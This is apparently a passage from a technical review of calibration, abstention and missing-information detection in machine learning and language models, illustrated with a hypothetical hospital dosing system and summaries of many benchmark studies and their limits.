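Researchers distinguish *covariate shift*, where the mix of cases changes but the relation between features and outcomes stays the same, from *concept shift*, where that relation changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that multicalibration over a rich enough collection of groups protects against covariate shift. It identifies missing variables as one cause of concept shift and proposes an extended form of multicalibration to address it. The same rise in supplement use is a covariate shift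 for the system that uses the supplement field and a concept shift for the system that lacks it.

Recalibrating the no-field system on recent patients would lower its forecast to 50% and its score to 0.25, which is again 0.08 worse than the score of the system with the field. The hospital would have to recalibrate again each time supplement use changed.

### Whether language models predict their own success

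Many language models are not calibrated even on average. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to the tasks they could solve.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine contracts in a row, earning $1 for a success and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model would fail half of them. Some models became less overconfident as failures accumulated, but all continued to predict success more than half the time. In a third experiment, the models gave new estimates after each step of longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially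 less so. In the first two experiments, the researchers ran the models without hidden reasoning to stop them from solving the task before giving an estimate.

The gap between predicted and actual success was larger on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They dropped 13 that were already solved or had faulty statements. The model's average estimate for the other 87 was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%).

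The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%. About 0.27 of this was calibration error, calculated from the five confidence bands in the paper. The estimates still had some value for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. For example, it gave itself a 90% chance on one problem that depended on inequalities it could not prove. Because the model picked only problems it was confident about, the study cannot show how it would rate a typical conjecture.

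Models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the worst being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

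A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models usually stated 25% confidence on these. This is a good sign, but the questions make it obvious what the model doesn't know, so they only test whether it recognises a known unknown.

Calibration also varies between models and between sets of questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models about their ability to answer standard and hard questions. The GPT model's average estimate was within half a percentage point of its accuracy on the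 standard set but 43 points too high on the hard set, so testing only the standard questions would not have revealed its overconfidence on the hard ones.

### A defective question or a gap in knowledge

A low confidence score does not show why a model is uncertain. The model may lack knowledge that a search could supply, or the question may be incomplete, in which case the model should ask the user. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could distinguish these cases, using more than 3,500 questions. The models could answer, label the question "data uncertain" if it was ambiguous or lacked information, or label it "model uncertain" if it was beyond their abilities.

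The defective questions included mathematics problems with a condition removed and questions with no objective answer. The sound questions were hard ones, such as olympiad problems and factual questions that normally require a search. A "model uncertain" label counted as correct when the model had failed to answer a sound question. The researchers scored each label with *F1*, which combines the share of relevant cases that received the label with the share of uses of the label that were correct. A perfect score is 100.

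| Model | Knowledge questions, defective | Knowledge questions, own limits | Reasoning questions, defective | Reasoning questions, own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without thinking | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
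| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting defective questions and worse at admitting their own limits. The scores for defective questions are less impressive than they look, because a model that called every question defective would score 67, and many of the models scored only slightly higher.

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate on reasoning problems than the ordinary version, but it scored zero for recognising its own limits on them, compared with 84.8 for the ordinary version. Models also confused flawed questions with questions beyond their ability. Some treated a problem about two chocolate makers as too hard for them when it lacked a necessary quantity. Others called a question about a joke removed from Wikipedia vague when they didn't know the answer.

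The defective and sound questions also came from different datasets. Many of the defective mathematics problems were altered versions of school exercises, while the sound ones were olympiad problems, so a model could do well by labelling easy-looking problems defective and hard-looking ones beyond its ability. A fairer comparison would use two versions of each problem, one complete and one with a necessary condition removed.

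Training can help a model distinguish its own limits from defects in a question. Ren and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for correct answers and correct labels on 5,000 mathematics problems, and its score for recognising its own limits on reasoning questions rose from 23.3 to 53.5. Ordinary training on answerable problems alone lowered the score for spotting defective reasoning questions from 68.6 to 21.4.

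The missing supplement field fits neither label. "Which drug is more likely to help this patient?" is a sound question, and the system without that field can answer it correctly from its records.

### What good calibration buys

Users of a calibrated system can take its probabilities at face value. If the system gives each of a hospital's 1,000 patients a 70% chance that treatment will work, the hospital can expect about 300 to need further treatment and can plan for them. No decision rule based only on the stated probability can do better on average than one that treats it as the true probability.

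Better calibration should also improve language models' decisions. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues found that the models chose roughly rationally given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, which led to poor decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts and its profits rose, although it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

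Even badly calibrated estimates can help allocate effort if they rank tasks well. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. Recalibrating against enough past results could also bring the estimates down to realistic levels. Calibrated estimates are even more useful when a system has to decide whether to answer, because if it answers only when its estimate is at least 80%, at least 80% of its answers should be correct.

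*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent by rewarding stated confidence that matched the eventual outcome. On simulated household tasks, the agent's early confidence became a usable warning of which tasks it would fail, with no loss in its success rate. Its confidence became better at distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, but no better at showing which of several attempts at the same household task would succeed.

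## When a system can abstain

To *abstain* is to decline to answer or act. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out that a classifier should abstain whenever the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when its answer has more than an 80% chance of being correct. This doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, for a yes-or-no question, it is enough to determine whether the probability of "yes" is above 80%, below 20% or in between.

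### Referring patients to a doctor

Suppose a dosing system can refer a patient to a doctor instead of prescribing. A failed treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.25. The no-field system estimates a 30% chance that the drug will fail, so it refers everyone. If a referral counts as a loss of 0.35 instead, it refers no one. It has no basis for referring some patients and treating others, because its estimate is the same for every patient.

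A system that knows whether each patient takes the supplement can be selective. The drug fails for 10% of patients who do not take it, and the alternative fails for 40% of those who do. When a referral costs 0.25, the system treats everyone who does not take the supplement and refers everyone who does. The average cost per patient is

2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.15

compared with 0.25 for the no-field system.

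The blank-field system makes the same referrals as the no-field system, because Chow's rule uses only the expected failure rate, which is 30% for both. But the blank-field system can calculate that phoning the patient first is worth up to 0.10. Someone who saw only the referrals could not tell which system was unaware of the supplement.

The rule also depends on correct probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates are wrong, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. For example, if supplement use rises to two-thirds, the no-field system should refer everyone even at a referral cost of 0.35, but it keeps prescribing. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class.

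### When future cases resemble past ones

In *selective prediction*, a designer sets a maximum error rate for the answers a system gives and has it answer as many cases as possible, instead of penalizing abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that the best strategy still relies on each case's expected error, with some random choices where needed.

Suppose a hospital accepts a 15% failure rate among the patients its system treats. A system that knows which patients take the supplement can treat everyone who does not take it and a random 40% of those who do, which is 80% of all patients. The no-field system cannot meet the target by treating fewer people, because the drug fails for 30% of any randomly selected group.

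*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The no-field system could reach 90% only with the set "works or fails", which is correct for every patient but gives the doctor no information.

The guarantees for these methods usually assume *exchangeability*, which means that past and future cases are alike enough that their order makes no difference. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use this assumption to turn any uncertainty score into a rule for abstaining:

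1. Run the model on questions with known answers, recording its uncertainty score and whether it was right.
2. For each possible cut-off, take the *n* answers with scores at or below it and find the share that were wrong.
3. Add a safety margin to get an upper bound on the true error rate. One version adds √(ln(1/γ)/2*n*), where γ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low.
4. Choose the highest cut-off whose bound is within the target, or report that the target is unattainable.

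If *K* cut-offs are fixed in advance and γ = δ/*K*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method returns either no cut-off or one that meets the target.

Suppose the no-field system has 1,000 past patients, 300 of whom did not improve on the drug. All 1,000 have the same score, so there is only one cut-off to test. With γ at 5%, the bound is 30% plus 3.9%, or 33.9%. The method would accept a target of 35% but not 20%.

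Like calibration, the 35% guarantee holds only on average. It still holds when a variable is missing, as long as that variable's distribution doesn't change. It would fail, for example, if supplement use rose to two-thirds.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven older open models. With a target error rate of 10% on commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-14B answered 87% of them and got 9.2% of those wrong. Vicuna-13B answered only 13%. With a 5% target, the method found a cut-off for Vicuna-13B in 14 of 100 trials, and the average error rate in those trials was 5.5%. The theorem allows this because a trial with no cut-off counts as a success. The experiments also left out the division by *K*, so the proof does not strictly cover them, although error rates were nearly always within the target.

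### Learners that know what they know

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a different guarantee in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). For each case, the learner must either make an accurate prediction or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it receives the answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, and there is a limit on how often it can say "I don't know". The cases can come in any order and any mix, so the future need not resemble the past. But the true rule must be among the learner's hypotheses.

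A learner with a short list of definite rules can keep every rule that fits the cases so far and predict only when the remaining rules all agree. Each time it says "I don't know," it learns the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with four rules says it at most three times.

Suppose the drug always works without the supplement and never works with it. The no-field system records only age, and its four rules are that the drug works for everyone, for no one, only for older patients, or only for younger ones. The first patient is older and does not take the supplement. The rules give different predictions for this patient, so the system says "I don't know". The drug works, which leaves "everyone" and "only older patients". The second patient is also older but takes the supplement. Both remaining rules predict success, so the system confidently predicts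 that the drug will work, but the drug fails.

The failure eliminates the last two rules, so the system can infer that its list was incomplete but not what was missing. Unawareness breaks this guarantee whenever it leaves the true rule off the list, even if the patient population never changes. Unawareness does no harm if the list still contains a true hypothesis, such as the 70% success rate in the original example.

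### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system can also use *out-of-distribution detection*, abstaining when a case looks unlike its training data. This can help with possibilities nobody thought of. At a hospital that has only treated adults, a system could refer the first child because the recorded age is unusual, even though no one wrote a rule about children. The same detector might flag a note that mentions a new supplement.

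A detector can only catch novelty that appears in the input, though. On the no-field system's form, patients who take the supplement look the same as those who do not, so a detector that uses only the form cannot tell them apart. A detector may also flag harmless novelties, such as a new date format.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar cases could learn to detect unfamiliar ones nearly as well as the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar cases were. They proved that, under mild conditions, this is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a familiar patient and an unfamiliar one could have the same record. The system should accept that record if nine in ten patients who have it are familiar cases, and flag it if nine in ten are unfamiliar. The training data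 are the same in both situations, so the system cannot learn from them which decision is better.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a detector may be unable to learn where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues found conditions under which it can learn this, such as a finite number of possible inputs combined with a suitable class of detectors. These conditions help with an unusual value of a variable that the inputs include, but not with a variable that they leave out.

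### AbstentionBench

Language models can abstain in ordinary words, without a cut-off or a detector. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It counted any response that avoided a direct answer as an abstention, including caveats and requests for clarification. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

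The six scenarios in the benchmark differ in how clearly the question points to what is missing:

| Scenario | Example | The variable that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | A question about an unsolved problem | Named in the question |
| Stale | A fact that changed after the model's training | Named |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds | Named, but wrongly taken for granted |
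| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no agreed answer | Implied (whose view counts) |
| Underspecified intent | A question whose answer depends on an unstated country | Implied |
| Underspecified context | How much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg | Implied (the dog's weight) |
| Underspecified context | A medical question without the patient's description | Mostly absent |

The models did best on questions with unknown answers. On one such dataset, they abstained almost every time they should have, while on the medical questions they almost never did. This fits the idea that absent variables are harder to notice than named ones, but the evidence is weak. The medical questions were multiple-choice, which may discourage abstention, and models also struggled with false premises stated in the question.

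None of the scenarios fully matches the missing supplement field. The people who built these datasets either removed information they knew was necessary or wrote questions they knew had no answer. They could not include a question that lacked a variable they had overlooked themselves.

Larger models were barely better at abstaining, and models with extra training in reasoning were much worse:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
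|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

Reasoning training lowered abstention by an average of 24 percentage points across the two pairs. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training rewards definite answers. The effect may not apply to every reasoning model, since OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions and showed no clear trend when it reasoned for longer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few mistaken abstentions.

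### Newer models

Later studies found similar effects of reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions tended to be better at abstaining. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 abstained less often when it was set to reason more.

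Tsvilodub and colleagues then rewarded models for stopping once they had worked out whether any information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may have partly learned what unanswerable questions in those benchmarks look like.

Training a model to abstain more does not necessarily help it choose when to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, and its share of correct answers on answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. When it did answer, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original model, much as if it had chosen which questions to decline at random.

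*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound and the other had a defect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent scored on a pair only if it carried out the sound task and declined the defective one. Acting at random would succeed on at most 25% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, models scored 61% when a tool was missing or failed, but 40% when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. Agents can also abstain too late. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

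Paired questions can also show whether a model is responding to the defect or just abstains often. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. Four of the models show the range:

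| Model | Abstained with the right answer available | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average across all eight models. Astra abstained on 74% of the defective questions but nearly as often on the sound ones, so a test using only defective questions would overstate how well it recognises them. Wilcox and colleagues call abstentions on the sound questions false, but many may have been sensible, because the questions concern specific findings from research papers and a model that doesn't know the finding has good reason to decline. Language models also wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some of the supposedly right answers may be wrong.

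### Abstaining because the option is there

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether offering an "Unknown" option alone makes models abstain. A revised version covers three 2026 models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. On logic questions whose answer was always true or false, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time when it was added as a third option, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions had little effect.

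The researchers then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these questions but abstained because of the prompt. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had almost the same effect.

Many of the abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty, despite the 66%. A model could score 66% by answering only about 32% of the questions reliably and guessing on the rest, because half of its guesses would be correct. Even if each answer had a 66% chance of being correct, Chow's rule would favor abstaining when the penalty for declining is less than 0.34 times the penalty for an error. The unrelated words are also consistent with uncertainty, since one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder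 for it. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when the premises left the answer open.

The models' explanations for abstaining were less reliable. When asked whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because it had no answer, they gave the second reason in 94.6–100% of cases, even though all of these problems had answers.

*Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes three reasons to abstain: the question cannot be answered, the model is not confident enough, or answering would conflict with human values. A model might reply "I don't know" for any of these reasons, or in reaction to the format of the prompt, so an abstention alone does not show what the system recognised. If a model responds to the question about the dog's dose by asking how much the dog weighs, that is much better evidence that it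 has noticed what is missing.

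## Tests of whether models notice missing information

*Missing-information detection* means recognising that a problem lacks information needed to solve it, and saying what is missing. Testers need to know what is missing to mark the responses, so researchers usually start with a complete problem and remove something from it.

### A constraint problem with one value missing

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, describe a reasoning problem by five components:

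- X, the variables
- D, the values each variable could take
- C, the constraints, which are rules relating the variables
- A, the values that the problem gives
- *y*, the target variable, whose value the solver has to find

A variable is *known* if the problem gives its value or if the constraints and the given values determine it. A problem is *underspecified* if its target variable is not known. A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would make the target known, and a problem is *1-sufficient* if learning one variable's value would be enough.

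For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now? If *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ is the number she ate, the constraint is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where the target *y* is the number she has now. The only given value is *x*₁ = 1. The right question is to ask for *x*₀, because *x*₁ is already known and learning *x*₀ would determine *y*. The model can ask for *x*₀, ask for *x*₁, or ask nothing. Someone guessing at random among these three options would need two tries on average.

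Most of the logic and planning problems are much larger, with about 40 variables on average. Models from early 2025 chose correctly on more than 80% of the school mathematics problems but on fewer than half of the logic and planning problems, including some they could solve when no information was missing.

The missing variable in these problems is always in X, and only its value is missing from A. The blank-field dosing system is in the same situation. The no-field system's X is too small, but its problem is still complete by this definition because its records already show which drug works more often.

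### Removing a premise

*Premise masking* turns ordinary problems into incomplete ones. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, do it as follows:

1. Take a solvable mathematics problem and find the sentences that contain numbers.
2. Remove one of these sentences.
3. Check automatically whether anyone could still solve the problem, and keep it only if not.
4. Save the removed sentence, to supply if the model asks for it.
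5. Mix the incomplete problems with an equal number of complete ones, so that a model cannot succeed by always reporting a gap.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, take more care in choosing which premise to change. A language model first draws a graph of the steps from the given premises to the answer. The researchers then remove or alter a premise that the solution depends on and have the problem rewritten to read naturally. A language model also checks the results. On a sample of 556 candidate problems, human experts agreed with 94.4% of its verdicts that a problem was unanswerable.

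The check in step 3 has the side effect of discarding the problems that resemble unawareness, where a reader sees no gap and confidently gives a wrong answer. Suppose Janet had twelve eggs, ate one and dropped two, which leaves nine. Removing the number she started with makes the problem unsolvable, so it stays in the test. If the sentence about the dropped eggs is removed instead, the problem still looks complete and the answer appears to be eleven, so the check discards it.

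There is good reason to discard the example about Janet's eggs. Nothing in the text suggests that she dropped any, so it would be unfair to fault a model for answering eleven. A fair test of unawareness needs a variable that the text omits but that general knowledge would bring to mind.

### Knowing that something is missing and knowing what

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Harvard and Google DeepMind extended QuestBench to problems with several missing values. If Janet also bought some eggs, for instance, the solver has to ask both how many she started with and how many she bought. They write *k* for the size of the smallest sufficient set, so *k* is 2 in this example. Their test has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

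On the logic problems, the models first estimated *k* by choosing a number from 0 to 4 or "not sure". They chose 0, meaning that the problem was complete, only 0.6% of the time. But when *k* was 2 or more, they were right less than half the time, and when *k* was exactly 2, they guessed too low over four times as often as too high.

The models then had to select the missing variables. None chose the exact set more than 40% of the time when *k* was 2, or more than 20% when it was 3. Telling them the true *k* helped only a little. The models solved the problems when given the missing values, so their difficulty was working out what to ask.

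The 0.6% figure comes from problems that all lacked information, and the models were asked how many more variables they needed. It therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed a gap without that hint, or how often they would have reported one in a complete problem.

In the interactive version, a model asked for one variable per turn and decided when to stop and answer. On the logic problems, when a poor first question was followed by a good one, 12 of the 14 models gathered enough information almost as often as when their first question was good, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

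Huang and colleagues also examined the models' visible reasoning before the first question. A model was more likely to recover from a poor start if more of this reasoning was about the variables it needed. General remarks that information was missing barely predicted recovery.

### Asking without a menu

*MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) has models ask for missing information in their own words, rather than choose from a menu that shows every variable they could ask about. Each of its 2,310 problems lacks exactly one necessary fact, which a second model (GPT-4o-mini) holds. The second model provides the fact if a request matches it and otherwise declines. The tested model gets three, six or nine attempts, depending on the problem's difficulty.

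The problems come from 22 families. In half of them, the same kind of fact is always missing, such as the prior probability in a problem about Bayes' rule. In the other half, the missing fact varies from problem to problem, so the solver has to find out which coefficient or resistor is missing.

| Model, without worked examples | First request succeeded, fixed gap | First request succeeded, moving gap | Correct answer, fixed gap | Correct answer, moving gap |
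|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 66% | 61% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 | 60% | 67% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 77% | 35% | 55% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54% | 47% | 36% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 32% | 8% | 2% |

The four strongest models gave more correct answers on the moving gaps, which one might expect to be harder. Al Bateh and Saab attribute this to difficult calculations in several of the fixed-gap families. That doesn't explain why three of these models also made better first requests when the gap moved. A possible reason is that the second model holds only one fact when any of several would have solved the problem. In one family of linear equations with a fixed gap, GPT-5.1's first request succeeded only 13% of the time, but it eventually solved all 60 problems.

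Asking for missing information and solving the problem are also separate skills. GPT-5.1 failed to obtain the missing fact in 20% of all problems, and in another 11% it obtained the fact but answered incorrectly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 13% and 39%.

### Detecting a gap and answering anyway

A model may notice a gap and still answer as if there were none. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A language model judged whether the tested model had recognised in its reasoning that something was missing, and whether it abstained in its final answer. Before any extra training, two open reasoning models noticed about half of the gaps but abstained on only about a fifth of the incomplete problems. When they noticed a gap, they abstained about 40% of the time.

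Gu and colleagues then trained the models to judge whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it. If a model judged the problem unanswerable, it had to abstain.

| Model | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Correct on complete problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| Same model, told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
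| Same model, trained to judge first | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Same model, told to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Same model, trained to judge first | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap. Much of this is due to the required format, which makes a model stop once it has written "unanswerable". Noticing gaps is harder to train. The Qwen model noticed no more of them after training than with a simple instruction, and it still missed over a quarter.

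Models often identify missing information early. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models identified what was missing from unanswerable questions within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning. In the same study, 83 people judged which questions were answerable. They recognised the unanswerable ones well above chance and spent about as long on them as on the answerable ones.

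Agents may keep acting even when information is obviously missing. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through a task, replaced the task description with "xxxx" and allowed them to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action in 81% of its responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science laboratory and 95% in an online shop. In the household, it did so 99.7% of the time when earlier events suggested a next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but 28.9% of the time when it still had a choice to make. Some agents took an action even after writing that the task was missing.

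Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that training on recorded examples may contribute to this, because a model can often predict the next action from the recent history without using the task description. When they fine-tuned seven smaller models on such examples, the models' attention to the task description generally fell, even though every example included it in full.

### Rewarding models for asking

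Qiu and colleagues train models in two stages. A model earns a reward for reporting that a problem is incomplete, and the reward halves with each turn the model delays. It then receives the missing sentence and earns a larger reward for a correct solution. Asking for information on a complete problem is penalized. The smallest gain was modest, but Qwen2.5-1.5B went from detecting 4.6% of incomplete problems to 90.8%, and from solving 1.8% of them to 61.6%.

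The model only has to write "insufficient information" in its answer field to ask for help, so the detection score doesn't show whether the model could have said which sentence was missing.

Tong and colleagues reward the content of the response. Applied to Janet's eggs, their scale works like this:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks how many eggs Janet started with | 1.0 |
| Answers "one fewer than she started with" | 0.6 |
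| Declines because the problem is incomplete | 0.3 |
| Answers "eleven, assuming she started with twelve" | −0.3 |
| Answers "eleven" | −1.0 |

The test used 274 incomplete problems that people had checked. Training Qwen3-8B only on complete problems lowered its score from 22.8 to 8.7, because that training rewards definite answers. Training it to say "I don't know" raised the score to 48.7, and training with the scale above raised it to 51.7. The last comparison favours the paper's own method, since the test grades responses by the same categories as the training. Models learned to decline early in training, but learned more slowly to ask questions and give conditional answers.

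### What the tests give away

These tests differ in how much they reveal about the missing variable.

| What the model is given | Tests |
|---|---|
| The variable is on a list | QuestBench; Huang and colleagues' problems in mathematics, logic, biology and medicine |
| The text or a formula implies the variable | The masked mathematics problems of Qiu and colleagues, Tong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues; MIRA-Math; the dog's weight in AbstentionBench; the "xxxx" task |
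| The model has to think of the variable | Huang and colleagues' games of 20 Questions; Li, Zhang and colleagues' pairs of everyday scenarios, such as whether to walk or drive |

The tests are ordered by what they measure, not by difficulty. Models did badly at choosing sets of variables from a list in long logic problems, but most could ask for a missing resistor in their own words.

When a problem lists or implies its variables, the model only has to find the one that lacks a value, not think of a variable that nobody has mentioned. This is also true of MIRA-Math's moving gaps, because an equation with a blank coefficient shows where the blank is. A problem about Bayes' rule may have no visible blank, but anyone who knows the formula can see that it needs a prior. These tests measure whether a model recognises a known unknown. That skill is useful because people often leave numbers out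 of their questions, but a model could score perfectly on all of these tests and still recommend a drug without thinking of supplements.

In 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to guess a hidden animal, place, food or object. It must think of useful properties itself, such as whether an animal has feathers. But it is told in the rules that it lacks information and should ask, so it doesn't have to notice this on its own.

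The pairs of everyday scenarios come closest to a test of unawareness because the prompt never mentions the constraint or hints that anything is missing. But the model must choose between two actions, so it can pick the right one without thinking of the constraint, and it cannot ask questions. Huang and colleagues list missing rules and unknown constraints as topics for future work.

### Certificates of ignorance

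In *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, Sahoo (2026) claims to address unknown unknowns directly by training Qwen3-14B to respond to a question with a "certificate" instead of an answer. The certificate describes the gap in the model's knowledge, lists the concepts needed to fill it, and gives a proposed search query and the model's confidence that it doesn't know the answer.

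Sahoo had Qwen3-14B itself write the questions by combining pairs of questions from different fields, such as biology and economics, into single questions that required knowledge of both. This produced 7,347 supposed unknown unknowns. Sahoo kept questions with a high enough confidence score for being unknown unknowns, but that score doesn't establish that the model was unable to answer them. A model trained on a lot of text from both fields could still answer such a question easily.

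To check the categories, Sahoo trained a classifier to tell known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns apart by how much the model's responses varied when the question was rephrased. It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and recognised only 19% of the known knowns. The three kinds of question also came from different sources. The known knowns were standard exam questions and the unknown unknowns were the combined ones, so even this small advantage over guessing could reflect differences in style.

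The training reward is

0.5 × (overlap between the search query and reference concepts) + 0.3 × (concepts listed ÷ 3, up to a maximum of 1) + 0.2 × (1 if the format is valid)

A certificate in the right format that lists any three concepts scores 0.5 out of 1, even if the concepts are unrelated to the question. The trained model produced valid certificates 99.5% of the time and almost always listed at least four concepts, which shows that it learned the format. On a measure of overlap with the reference concepts, it scored 0.0436, compared with 0.0421 for the original model, and only 27% of the responses improved. All the questions in this evaluation were supposed to be beyond the model, so a model that claimed ignorance about everything would not have been penalized.

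A more basic problem with using certificates to detect unawareness is that an unaware agent can't list a missing variable it doesn't have in mind. A model that correctly writes "I would need to know how this supplement affects the liver" is reporting a known unknown. If a model suspects a gap but can't say what is missing, it is aware of its unawareness, but the reward still encourages it to list three concepts.

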